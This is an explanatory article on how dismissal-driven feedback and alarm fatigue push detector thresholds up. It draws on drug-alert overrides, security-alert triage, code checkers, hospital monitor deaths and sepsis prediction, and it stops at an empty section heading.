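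Spam filters show that one-sided feedback can also push a threshold down. Users see the spam that reaches their inbox and can report it, but they may never check the junk folder for legitimate mail, so false alarms can go unnoticed. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper on comparing machine predictions with human decisions, describes a similar gap in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them, so a judge never finds out that a detention was unnecessary. Feedback raises a detector's threshold when people check only the cases it flags.

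Data have "selective labels" when earlier decisions determined which outcomes anyone observed. Such data make a system hard to evaluate as well as hard to train. The core problem, according to D'Amour (2025) in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, is that the evaluation data come from the decision system that people are trying to improve. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates only under two assumptions. Among cases with the same recorded details, whether a case has a label must be unrelated to its outcome, and every type of case must have some chance of getting a label. A detector with a fixed threshold breaks the second assumption if people check only its alarms, because cases below the threshold have no chance of getting a label.

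Experiments show that partial feedback can improve or worsen detection. In *STRAL*, Ndichu, Ozawa and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded security alerts through a screening program that kept learning and compared the results with those of a frozen copy. The program asked for labels on the cases with the highest scores and those closest to its threshold, so it learned little about cases far below the threshold. In one version, false positives fell by 73%, but recall also fell, from 10.1% to 5.3%. Precision, calculated from the same counts, rose from about 65% to 78%, so the usual measures would have improved even though the program lost nearly half its detections.

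In the main version, the learning program raised recall from 36% to 40% but also produced 2.5 times as many false positives. It missed 40% of the important alerts that the frozen copy had caught, a loss that isn't visible in the overall recall figure. Ndichu, Ozawa and colleagues supplied correct labels immediately, including some for cases below the threshold, which is better feedback than most operators provide.

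### When operators dismiss real alarms

So far we have assumed that every alarm marked as false was false. *Automated False Positive Filtering for esNetwork Alerts* (2022) describes a security log in which some of the alarms marked as false were true. When a group of signals contained repeats of the same true alarm, the system marked one as true and the rest as false positives, because analysts did not need to hear about it again. Any program trained on this log would therefore learn to treat most repeats of a real alarm as harmless.

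Operators can also mistake nuisance alarms for false ones. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite figures from one security centre, where 49% of alerts correctly matched the activity described in a rule, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. If analysts mark these alerts as false, software may learn to ignore the same activity when an attacker is responsible. A successful alarm can also look false, as when a driver brakes in response to a collision warning and no collision follows.

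Suppose that operators dismiss half of all true alarms at random, and that software learns its probabilities from their verdicts. Its estimates will be half the true values, so a threshold of 9.1% on the estimates is equivalent to a threshold of 18.2% on the true probability. In the running example, with 1% of misses reported, recall would fall from 49% to 38%. The wrong dismissals would do much less harm if every miss were reported, lowering recall only from 93% to 90%.

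The wrong labels would also make the detector look worse than it is. About 44% of its alarms would now be real, but only 22% would be logged as real, which might lead operators to raise the threshold again. People may also dismiss more true alarms when most alarms are false. If so, wrong labels would be most common in the detectors that already attract the most complaints.

### When a quieter detector catches more

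End-to-end recall is the detector's recall multiplied by the share of true alarms that people act on. Raising the threshold lowers the detector's recall but may raise that share. Suppose operators act on 40% of true alarms at the 0.1% threshold and 90% at the 9.1% threshold. End-to-end recall is then 0.933 × 0.40, or 37%, at the lower threshold and 0.486 × 0.90, or 44%, at the higher one. In this case, the operators would have been right to complain, even though the detector itself now misses about half of all events.

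The quieter detector leads operators to act on more failures only if the response rate rises by a larger factor than recall falls. Here recall falls from 93.3% to 48.6%, so the response rate must rise by a factor of more than 1.92. That is impossible if operators already act on more than 52% of true alarms, because the response rate can't exceed 100%. A smaller change in the threshold might work better. The 1.0% threshold in the table, with a recall of 77%, would do better than both of the others if operators acted on more than 57% of its true alarms.

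The rates of 40% and 90% are assumptions, and the hospital studies in the previous section mostly measured how quickly nurses responded, not how many real events they acted on. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) examines the same trade-off for weather warnings. It assumes that the share of people who comply is *t*^λ, where *t* is the probability threshold for a warning and λ measures people's intolerance of false alarms. If λ is 0, everyone always complies. If protective action costs 1% of the loss it prevents, the ordinary cost rule sets the threshold at 1%. But with λ at about 0.2 and confident forecasts fairly common, the best threshold was about 30%, and using it cut the expected cost by more than half.

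The advantage was much smaller for rare events. When confident forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saved less than 5%. People then acted only on nearly certain warnings, which forecasters could seldom issue.

In the running example, a fairly small change in λ reverses the formula's result. When λ is 0.2, end-to-end recall is 23% with the 0.1% threshold and 30% with the 9.1% threshold, so the quieter detector, with the 9.1% threshold, is better. When λ is 0.1, recall is 47% with the 0.1% threshold and 38% with the 9.1% threshold, so the louder detector is better. Roulston and Smith describe the relation between false alarms and compliance as poorly understood, and say it may depend on recent experience and on what other people are doing.

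Multiplying the two rates also leaves out events that people notice without an alarm. If operators noticed a fifth of the events that the detector failed to flag, end-to-end recall in the example would be 54% for the quieter detector and 39% for the louder one. But operators who trust that no alarm means no problem may stop looking. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) models how people combine an aid's signals with their own judgement. People who trust a poor aid too much can perform worse than they would without it.

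A better sensor can avoid the trade-off. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (2019) models an authority that orders evacuations and employees who decide whether to obey. In its worked example, a real threat exists 0.1% of the time. Employees always comply if the detection technology is good enough. With weaker technology, they do not always comply, because the authority cannot be confident enough that a threat is real.

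The case for raising a threshold is therefore strongest when people ignore most alarms but would respond to many more of them if there were fewer. It is weak when people already act on most true alarms, or when they respond slowly because of short staffing and would still do so with fewer alarms. An organisation cannot determine which of these situations it is in from dismissals alone, because they don't show how many events the detector misses or how many true alarms people act on.

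## Systems that learn from dismissals: drug alerts, security alerts and code checkers

Dismissals are easy to record, and engineers have used these records to decide which alarms to stop showing in software that warns doctors about prescriptions, software that sorts security alerts, and programs that search code for bugs.

### Drug alerts

When a doctor enters a prescription, hospital software compares it with the patient's record and may warn of an allergy, a clash with another drug or a dose too high for weak kidneys. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, often by choosing a reason from a menu. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Pharmacists or physicians then checked the reasons for overrides against guidelines and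 patients' charts, and judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study.

Override rates are a poor guide to whether an alert is useless. In an outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, clinicians overrode 77% of drug-allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. The study's reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. A program that learned only from overrides would treat the two kinds of alert almost identically.

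Poly and colleagues suggest revising allergy alerts early because most allergy overrides were appropriate, but that advice may not suit every hospital. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals where clinicians overrode 95% of about 4.4 million alerts. In a sample of 307 alerts, clinicians overrode allergy alerts inappropriately more often than any other type.

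Only five of the 23 studies in the review looked at harm to patients, and all five reported more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care, reviewers judged 158 of 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts inappropriate. Of these, 45 put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure, 34 of serotonin syndrome (a potentially fatal drug reaction) and 26 of heart damage. The figures do not show how many patients were harmed.

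Overrides can be bad training data even when most of them are correct. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found that only 7.3% of alerts were clinically appropriate and that physicians responded inappropriately to 6% of all alerts. Almost two-thirds of those inappropriate responses were to appropriate alerts. Physicians therefore mishandled about half of the appropriate alerts, or roughly 4% of all alerts. This hospital seems to have come close to the previous section's example, which assumed that operators dismiss half of all true alarms.

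### Models that predict overrides

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, trained models on physicians' decisions about 6,453 prescriptions that had set off an alert at a Taiwanese teaching hospital. The models used the patient's age and sex, the diagnosis, the drug, the department and the physician's identity to predict whether the physician would accept the alert. Under the proposed design, the software would show an alert if the model predicted acceptance. Otherwise it would show nothing or a message that did not interrupt the physician. Physicians would also receive a weekly email listing all their alerts, though it could arrive days after the prescription.

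The best model recognised 87% of the alerts that physicians had accepted, so silencing every alert it predicted they would reject would have hidden the other 13%. About 18% of the hidden alerts would have been ones that physicians had accepted. The study did not check whether the rejected alerts were correct or whether any patient came to harm. Using the physician's identity as an input is also a problem, because a physician who habitually rejects alerts would then see fewer of them, including fewer of any kind that the physician had been wrong to reject.

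A stricter setting loses far fewer accepted alerts. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Liu and colleagues that used about 3.5 million alerts from 2019. Liu's group required their models to keep at least 99% of the alerts that users had acted on, and the best model could still filter out 54% of all alerts. At those rates, a year of use would hide nearly 1.9 million alerts, including about 3,000 that users would have acted on. But the 99% is based on users' responses, so if a doctor wrongly overrode an alert, hiding the next one like it would count as a success.

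Liu later used such predictions to suggest changes that people could inspect. According to VUMC News' *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024), her team at Vanderbilt University Medical Center trained a model on two years of responses to alerts. They examined why it predicted that certain alerts would fail and used those reasons to propose changes to the alert rules. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that 76 of the 1,727 proposals matched changes that staff later made by hand, and that interviews with clinicians supported another 20. Together, these 96 changes would have removed 9.3% of nearly 3 million alerts.

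Having people review each proposed change is safer than letting a model hide alerts directly, because a clinician can reject a change that would silence a useful warning. But agreement with clinicians doesn't measure missed harm. If staff changed the alerts in response to complaints, a model trained on dismissals could propose the same changes and repeat their mistakes.

Few studies of AI for drug alerts examine what the software misses. Graafsma and colleagues found ten studies that met their criteria, and hospitals had put only two of the systems into practice. No study tested its model on data from another institution. The studies most often measured the number of alerts, which fell by between 14% and 90%.

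One exception was a study by Corny and colleagues, whose software looked for prescribing errors instead of predicting overrides. It missed 26% of the orders that needed a pharmacist to intervene, but none of the missed errors was life-threatening. The older alert system missed 31% and raised a larger share of false alarms. The researchers could count the misses because they knew which orders needed intervention, including those the software had not flagged.

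Precision can also make a new system look like a better replacement than it is. In an Israeli hospital study by Segal and colleagues, clinicians considered 85% of a new system's alerts relevant, compared with 16% for the old system. But the old system raised an alert for 37.1% of prescriptions and the new one for only 0.4%. Per 1,000 prescriptions, that is about 59 relevant alerts from the old system and 3 from the new one. The hospital ran both systems, so it kept those 59 alerts, but a hospital that replaced its old system because of the higher precision might lose them.

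Removing drug alerts can still make patients safer. Graafsma and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Bakker and colleagues in which intensive care units kept only the drug-interaction alerts that were clinically relevant there. The number of high-risk drug combinations fell by 12%. The alerts were selected by their relevance to intensive care rather than by how often doctors had dismissed them.

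*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* also uses medical evidence, in this case signs that a patient has already tolerated the drug. Single-site studies have so far shown that suppressing alerts based on each prescriber's habits is feasible, according to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes using overrides more broadly, as evidence of clinicians' preferences for training clinical AI. A system trained this way could learn habitual overrides along with sound ones unless it had a way to separate them.

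### Security alerts that software closes

Analysts in security centres face a similar excess of alerts. Ndichu and colleagues describe how some cope by writing blanket suppression rules or skimming for the alerts that a tool rates most severe. Both habits leave gaps that a skilled attacker can exploit. AI could sort the alerts more carefully, but only a small subset of the 87 main studies in their survey tested a system in real operations.

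*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes an alert-triage system that the security company Sophos uses. An analyst who receives an alert either adds it to an investigation or closes it as harmless. Within five minutes, AACT updates its record of how often analysts have investigated alerts of that kind, both for that customer and across all customers. It uses these rates, among other information, to estimate the probability that an analyst would investigate the next alert. If the probability is below a threshold, the software closes the alert before anyone sees it. A series of dismissals can therefore lower the estimated probability for similar alerts within minutes, without retraining.

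To stop AACT from reinforcing its own decisions, Sophos excluded the alerts AACT had closed from its training data and sent analysts a sample of those it would otherwise have closed. The sample covered the different categories of alert, so it provided evidence about alerts below the threshold that dismissals alone could not provide.

Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Based on the sample, it wrongly closed an estimated 1.36% of the alerts worth investigating (its false negative rate), or less than one alert per customer per week. In all but two cases, AACT correctly handled another alert from the same security incident. It missed the other two incidents because analysts had mislabelled alerts.

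This is much stronger evidence than a fall in the number of alerts, because Sophos looked for misses. But the measurement still depends on analysts' judgment. If analysts consistently mistook one type of attack for harmless activity, AACT would learn to close those alerts, and the analysts checking the sample might make the same mistake. Turcotte and colleagues say customers report most labelling errors, but they can report only those they notice.

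Turcotte and colleagues also argue that analysts make more mistakes when they have more alerts to judge. If so, closing harmless alerts could raise end-to-end recall even though the software misses some real ones. They report that analysts now notify customers faster, which fits the argument but does not show that analysts make fewer mistakes.

Their comparison with an earlier system, DeepCASE, shows that measured recall depends heavily on which alerts an evaluation counts. In tests on public data, DeepCASE left an average of 8,558 of 127,152 alerts unscored because its confidence was too low or its training data contained nothing similar. About three quarters of the unscored alerts were malicious. DeepCASE's recall was 67% if those malicious alerts counted as misses and 93% if the calculation left them out. The higher figure would be misleading unless people examined the unscored alerts.

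### Lost and gained detections

A sample of closed alerts can show how many events a system misses, but not whether an update caused it to miss events it used to catch. Ndichu and Ozawa measured the effect of updates by comparing STRAL, the adaptive screening program from the previous section, with its frozen copy. A lost detection is an important alert that the frozen copy flagged and the learning program missed, while a gained detection is one that only the learning program flagged.

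Ndichu and Ozawa started both versions with the same threshold, set to allow at most 1,000 false positives per million harmless alerts in earlier data. When the pattern of scores changed, the learning program requested labels for some recent alerts and used them to update its model. The threshold stayed fixed, so any detections the program lost came from changes in the scores.

A third, guarded version tested each proposed update on already labelled alerts and installed it only if recall did not fall and the false positive rate did not rise. The table shows the results on four streams, with detections lost and gained relative to the frozen copy. AMiner and Wazuh are intrusion detection tools, and NAD-CD is a collection of network alerts whose patterns change over time.

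| Alert stream | Version | Recall | False positives | Detections lost | Detections gained | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMiner 1% | Frozen | 98.3% | 14 | – | – | 0 |
| AMiner 1% | Learning or guarded | 98.3% | 11 | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| AMiner 5% | Frozen | 95.5% | 6 | – | – | 0 |
| AMiner 5% | Learning or guarded | 95.5% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 64 |
| Wazuh | Frozen | 99.2% | 522 | – | – | 0 |
| Wazuh | Learning | 99.1% | 546 | 6 | 1 | 582 |
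| Wazuh | Guarded | 99.1% | 471 | 2 | 0 | 732 |
| NAD-CD | Frozen | 36.1% | 1,400 | – | – | 0 |
| NAD-CD | Learning | 40.3% | 3,517 | 2,328 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| NAD-CD | Guarded | 36.1% | 1,400 | 0 | 0 | 3,550 |

Learning reduced false positives by only three alerts (21%) on one AMiner stream and one alert (17%) on the other, and it lost no detections on either. On NAD-CD, the source of the previous section's main STRAL result, the learning program lost 2,328 of the frozen copy's detections, or 40%, and gained 3,000 others.

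The program gained 3,000 detections and lost 2,328, a net gain of 672. It also raised 2,117 more false positives, about three for each extra detection. If all the important alerts were equally serious, that would be worthwhile in most security work. But the dataset labels alerts only as important or not, so a few of the lost detections could matter more than all those gained.

Recall fell from 52.5% to 47.4% for alerts triggered by rules that had appeared in the original training data, but rose from 18.1% to 32.4% for alerts from new rules. A security team that tested the detector on familiar alerts before installing it could therefore be relying on results that no longer held. One possible reason for the drop is that each update used only the latest batch of labels, with no examples from the original training data to preserve what the model had learned.

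The guarded version rejected all 71 proposed updates on NAD-CD, so it kept every original detection but missed the 3,000 gains. It also used more labels than the unguarded program. On Wazuh it accepted seven updates and still lost two detections. Passing the test on old alerts can't guarantee good results on new ones. The test also compares overall recall, so an update could lose one detection and still pass by gaining another.

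The guard was more useful in the version described earlier, in which learning cut recall from 10.1% to 5.3%. With the guard, recall rose to 11.4% and false positives fell slightly, but the program needed 8,482 labels, compared with 1,982 without it. On the full NAD-CD collection of about 8.5 million alerts, the guard accepted one of 511 updates. That update added 1,935 detections and lost none. This required 25,550 labels. On the same data, the unguarded program gained 25,884 detections but lost 9,709.

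The choice of which alerts to label also affected the results. On NAD-CD, Ndichu and Ozawa tried updating the model at regular intervals with randomly chosen alerts instead of STRAL's usual high-scoring and borderline ones. Recall reached 44.7% with the same 2,000 labels, and this version lost only 835 detections and raised fewer false positives than the usual one. The timing of the updates also differed, so random selection may not explain the whole improvement. On Wazuh, regular updates with random labels changed nothing, while random labels requested after a change in scores led to nearly four times as many false positives as the frozen copy produced.

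All these labels came from the dataset, so the losses on NAD-CD were not caused by tired analysts dismissing real alerts. In a working security centre, labels may come late and some will be wrong, as they were in the two incidents that AACT missed. STRAL does not show how much worse the losses would be under those conditions.

### Code checkers

Static analysis tools search a program's code for bugs without running it. Developers read the warnings and decide which bugs to fix. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) describes selling such a tool through the company Coverity. When users did not understand a warning, they often marked it as a false positive, even if the bug was real. These labels lowered users' trust in the tool and made them quicker to dismiss the next complicated warning.

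Coverity responded partly by changing what it looked for. For years it left out checks for concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. These bugs were not especially hard to find, but they were hard to explain to users, so what the tool detected depended partly on what users could understand. Bessey and colleagues had a practical reason to accept this limit, because they found that people began to ignore the tool when more than about 30% of its warnings were false.

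Google has a formal policy of using developers' reactions to warnings to decide whether a code check stays on. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018), in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, count a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it. Developers can also click a button to mark a warning as not useful. If the rate of such clicks for a check exceeds 10%, the team disables the check until its author improves it.

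Under the cost rule from the first section, a check that is right 90% of the time is worth running only if a missed bug costs at least one ninth as much as a false alarm. A bug that costs more than that would justify a less precise check. A 10% limit on false alarms may suit warnings about style or minor faults, but it looks far too strict for a bug that could corrupt customers' data. The calculation omits the cost of developers ignoring other checks, which a noisy check can make them do, and Google had good reason to consider that cost. Google also tests and reviews its code, so a bug that one check misses may still be found.

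AI code reviewers comment on proposed changes, and the teams that build them also use developers' reactions to judge them. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that serves more than 12,000 people a week at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. One model looks for problems and a second filters out comments that are probably wrong. The team uses feedback to keep improving the system, and reports that 75% of its comments are correct. It also measures how often developers change the code that a comment refers to, which was 26.7% for Go programs.

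The gap between those two figures suggests that developers leave many correct comments unaddressed. Some of these comments may be trivial, and removing them would save time. Others may describe serious bugs that a developer misunderstood or had no time to fix. A reviewer tuned to raise the rate of code changes would learn to leave out both kinds.

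## Hospital alarms: deaths, and trials of cutting the number of alarms

A bug that a code checker misses can usually be fixed later, but a patient may die if a hospital monitor's alarm doesn't bring help. US regulators and accreditors have collected reports of such deaths since the early 2000s.

### The death at Massachusetts General Hospital

In January 2010, an elderly man at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston had a fatal heart attack while the crisis alarm on his heart monitor was off. Kowalczyk (2010) reported the hospital's first account in *Heart alarm was off; device issues spotlight a growing national problem*. A nurse discovered the emergency on a routine check. Administrators did not know why the alarm was off, but suggested that someone might have switched it off during an earlier crisis, thinking this would only pause the sound. They did not believe anyone had turned it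 off because it was annoying.

The monitor was still giving less urgent warnings. According to the Boston Globe's *Alarm fatigue linked to patient's death at Massachusetts General Hospital* (2010), the man's heart slowed and then stopped over about 20 minutes. Ten nurses on duty could not recall hearing the beeps at the central station or seeing the messages on three hallway signs. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (Lewandowska, Weisbrot and colleagues, 2020) quotes their reasoning that the nurses' failure to recall the alarms indicated fatigue. That is plausible, but the hospital's own investigation found that staff could not always hear alarms on a busy unit.

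The most urgent alarm was off for unknown reasons, and nobody responded to the others, because of fatigue, noise or both. The case is weak evidence that annoyed staff switch off alarms, but it shows how a disabled alarm can go unnoticed until a patient needs it. Within a day of the death, the hospital disabled the off switch on all 1,100 of its heart monitors. It also temporarily assigned a nurse in each unit to listen for alarms, but neither measure reduced the number of alarms.

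The Massachusetts Nurses Association (2011) republished accounts of several other deaths in Massachusetts, which had different causes. At one hospital in 2008, a sensor fell off a patient's chest and nurses did not hear the alarm, because the volume was low and staff were in a meeting. Investigators never found out who had turned it down. At another, a monitor's battery died and its screen showed a flat line for more than two hours, so no alarm sounded when the patient had a heart attack. Kowalczyk (2011) adds that the nurse in that case had a heavy workload and had not clearly asked for help. Investigators blamed a third death on alarm fatigue and said staff had felt no urgency about low- and mid-level alarms.

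Some staff suppressed alarms on purpose. George Mills, an engineer at the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, told Kowalczyk that inspectors in the early 2000s had found alarms muffled with gauze and tape. He said this stopped after an education campaign in 2005 and after monitors became harder to turn off, but that alarm problems had since returned. The VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Alarms on bedside physiological monitors* (2009) describes deaths and close calls at US veterans' hospitals in which alarms were off or too quiet. In one recovery room, a patient stopped breathing and staff could not hear the alarm from a few feet away.

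### Counting the deaths

The Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) gives the most widely quoted figures. Between January 2009 and June 2012, the commission received reports of 98 alarm-related events. Eighty patients died, 13 permanently lost some function, and five needed extra care or a longer stay. In 36 events someone had inappropriately turned an alarm off, in 30 the alarm system was absent or inadequate, in 25 staff could not hear the alarm in all areas, and in 21 the alarm settings were wrong. Some events had more than one cause.

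The Joint Commission also calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor, but gives no count for it and does not explain why the 36 alarms were off. Staff may have been tired of the noise, forgotten to turn an alarm back on or misunderstood the switch. Lewandowska and colleagues attribute all 98 events to an incorrect or delayed reaction, which leaves out the role of missing and inadequate alarms.

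State records suggest that ignored and silenced alarms were involved in a minority of deaths related to monitor alarms. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory lists 35 such deaths between June 2004 and December 2010. In 14 of them, staff had not connected the equipment. Six involved an inadequate response to an alarm and four involved a silenced alarm, together 29% of the deaths.

The largest count of deaths comes from a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database of problems with medical devices. The Joint Commission's alert gives 566 alarm-related deaths between January 2005 and June 2010, but its press release from the same day (Joint Commission, 2013) gives "more than 560" in "a recent four-year period". The deaths would average about 103 a year over the first period and about 141 a year over the second.

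Earlier FDA figures fit the longer period better, so the dates in the alert are probably correct. Clark, writing in a trade magazine, reports 81 deaths in 2005 and 109 in 2006. If the total of 566 is right, that leaves 376 deaths over the next three and a half years, or about 107 a year, almost the same as in 2006.

ECRI (2013), a nonprofit organisation that studies medical devices, gives a smaller figure of 216 deaths for the same five and a half years, based on manufacturers' reports. This count covers patient monitors, while the larger one probably also includes ventilators, drug pumps and other equipment. Kowalczyk (2010) described an earlier ECRI search of the FDA database that found 237 deaths between 2002 and 2004.

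| Reports | Period | Deaths | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA database | 2002–2004 | 237 | 79 |
| FDA database | January 2005–June 2010 | 566 | 103 |
| Manufacturers' reports, monitors only | January 2005–June 2010 | 216 | 39 |
| Joint Commission | January 2009–June 2012 | 80 | 23 |
| Pennsylvania | June 2004–December 2010 | 35 | 5 |

The same death can appear in more than one row, so the rows do not add up to a national total. All the counts are probably too low. Most reports to the Joint Commission are voluntary, and the commission warns that it receives reports of only a small proportion of events. It says its data cannot show how common these events are or whether they are increasing.

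A death can be reported as alarm-related only if someone realises that an alarm played a part. If a monitor stayed silent and a very sick patient died, staff might record a heart attack and look no further. The counts are therefore affected by the same one-sided feedback as the detectors. Publicity can raise the number of reports without any rise in deaths, and a report that mentions an alarm does not prove that a working alarm would have saved the patient.

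Even with a complete count of deaths, deciding how sensitive monitors should be would still require knowing how many patients were monitored, how many survived because of an alarm, and how many died because staff were busy with false alarms.

### Cutting the number of alarms

Different ways of reducing hospital alarms carry different risks. If a hospital widens the limits on a monitor, a patient may stay just inside the new limit for hours without setting off an alarm. If it adds a delay, brief changes no longer set off an alarm, and alarms for longer changes sound a few seconds late. Fresh electrodes and better skin preparation improve the signal, so they can remove false alarms without making the monitor miss more real events.

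*Reducing the Safety Hazards of Monitor Alert and Alarm Fatigue* (Jacques and Williams, 2016) cites a study by Welch in which lowering the oxygen limit to 88% and adding a 15-second delay cut alarms by more than 80%. Most of the reduction seems to have come from the delay. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, the Kenyan newborn study, reports Welch's finding that the delay alone could remove 70% of alarms and both changes together over 85%, which means the lower limit removed about half of the alarms that remained after the delay.

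Jacques and Williams also recommend adjusting limits for individual patients. For someone with chronic lung disease whose oxygen level is normally 88%, a clinician who would intervene at 80% might set the alarm there. Many hospitals require a doctor's order or two nurses' signatures for such a change. This slows useful adjustments but also makes it harder for one tired person to weaken an alarm.

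Two early projects in the United States greatly reduced the number of alarms. Johns Hopkins Hospital cut alarms on one unit from 300 to 100 per patient per day, according to the Massachusetts Nurses Association's *‘Alarm fatigue’ a factor in 2nd death*. A nurse with three patients would still have faced 300 alarms a day. These figures do not show whether the unit missed more emergencies after the reduction.

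*Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen and colleagues, 2014) describes two changes to the alarms on one unit at Boston Medical Center. The unit widened its heart-rate limits and required nurses to check the patient each time certain warnings sounded, where previously those warnings had stopped by themselves. Audible alarms fell by 89%. The team also looked for harm and found no adverse events linked to missed heart problems, and emergency calls for patients in cardiac arrest fell by half. This is encouraging, but the study compared one unit before and after the changes, and such calls are so rare on a single unit that the number could have halved by chance.

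Later projects have often measured how staff felt. Lewandowska and colleagues describe a hospital where Turmell and colleagues introduced a set of alarm-management practices. The number of alarms fell by 30%, and the share of staff who thought disturbing alarms were too frequent fell by 12%, but neither figure measures missed events.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue*, measured harm as well as alarm fatigue. They studied a recovery room in Henan, China, that receives more than 60,000 surgical patients a year. Between January and June 2024, staff introduced a package that included training, short alarm delays and alarm limits based on each patient's average readings. Alarm fatigue scores fell, and so did adverse outcomes related to alarm management.

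The package changed many things at once and the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show what effect the new limits had. The study also excluded patients who had an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Those transfers may include some of the most serious missed events, so the count could have improved even if the new settings delayed the detection of a few patients in severe trouble.

### The Kenyan oxygen study

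The 2026 Kenyan study proposes new limits for newborns but did not test them. The researchers analysed 16,212 hours of readings from 49 premature or very small babies. The monitors normally sounded when blood oxygen fell below 85% or rose above 96%. Half of the oxygen readings were outside these limits, mostly above 96%.

A high oxygen reading matters for a baby receiving extra oxygen, because too much can damage the eyes, but it is reassuring for a baby breathing ordinary air. The protocol recommended turning off the upper alarm for these babies, but staff did not always do so. About 57% of the oxygen alarms were for high readings. Turning off the upper alarm for babies on ordinary air would remove useless alarms without lowering recall.

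The proposal to lower the other limit from 85% to 80% is harder to judge. The main argument for it is that it would reduce alarms. The share of readings below the limit would fall from about 6% to 3.4%, so around 40% of the readings that now count as low no longer would. The study did not establish how many of those readings came from babies who needed help. Seven of the 49 babies died during the study, but the researchers did not examine whether alarms between 80% and 85% had preceded any of the deaths.

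The paper also recommends a standard 15-second delay, although its list of default settings already includes one. If that delay was working, a 10-second alarm could result from a change that lasted about 25 seconds. Short alarms would then be less trivial than they look, and following the recommendation might remove few of them.

### What a study with no reported harm can rule out

Suppose a hospital widens its alarm limits and none of the next 3,000 patients dies because of a missed event. If the true risk per patient is *p*, the chance of seeing no such deaths is (1 − *p*)^3,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1 in 1,000. The result therefore rules out a risk above about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, but it doesn't rule out smaller risks. In general, a study that finds no harm in *n* patients can rule out a risk above about 3/*n* at the same level of confidence.

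A smaller risk could still matter. Suppose that alarm failures kill 1 patient in 10,000 and that new settings double this to 2 in 10,000. Among 3,000 patients, a hospital using the new settings would expect 0.6 deaths from alarm failures and have a 55% chance of seeing none. A trial would need roughly 235,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase with a conventional statistical test. If hospitals used the new settings for a million patients, they would expect 100 extra deaths.

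Most alarm projects include far too few patients to detect a small change in the death rate, so "no adverse events" is weak evidence that they caused no harm. A small study would probably also miss the benefit if fewer alarms made staff more responsive and prevented 1 death in 10,000 patients.

Researchers can learn more from fewer patients if they start with known emergencies. They can replay the monitor data recorded before each one and check whether the new settings would still have raised an alarm. If the new settings flag all 300 emergencies that the old ones flagged, the same rule suggests that they miss no more than about 1% of such emergencies. The Kenyan paper cites similar analyses of the periods before resuscitation calls and urgent transfers, which found that less frequent alarms did not compromise monitoring. Replay measures recall directly, but it can miss emergencies that nobody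 recorded, and it cannot show whether staff would respond differently.

### Choosing a threshold for predicted illness

Newer alerts combine many measurements to estimate whether a patient will become seriously ill. Their thresholds matter as much as those on a bedside monitor, but hospitals often set them without knowing how many of these patients the alerts will miss.

The best-known example is a model sold by the medical-records company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic recommended an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital used 6. Wong and colleagues tested the model there in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). Of 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases.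 It therefore detected 33% of the sepsis cases (its recall), and 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis (its precision).

A different threshold could not have solved both problems, because the model's scores did little to separate patients with sepsis from the rest. For a randomly chosen pair of patients, one with sepsis and one without, the model would give the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

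Doctors had also recognised many of the cases the model detected. Wong and colleagues found that the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or 7% of all sepsis cases. These extra detections matter more than overall recall when a hospital is deciding whether the alerts are worthwhile.

The health news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had changed how the model defined the start of sepsis and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan results are for the earlier version. A hospital using the new version would still need to measure recall at its chosen threshold, because local training does not guarantee that the threshold is right.

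Complaints about false alarms also influence the design of new models. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) cites clinicians' experience of false positives as one reason to seek an alternative to NEWS2, the standard warning score in English hospitals. As with the Israeli drug alerts in the previous section, higher precision alone would not make the new model better than NEWS2.

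### Alerts that summon a response team

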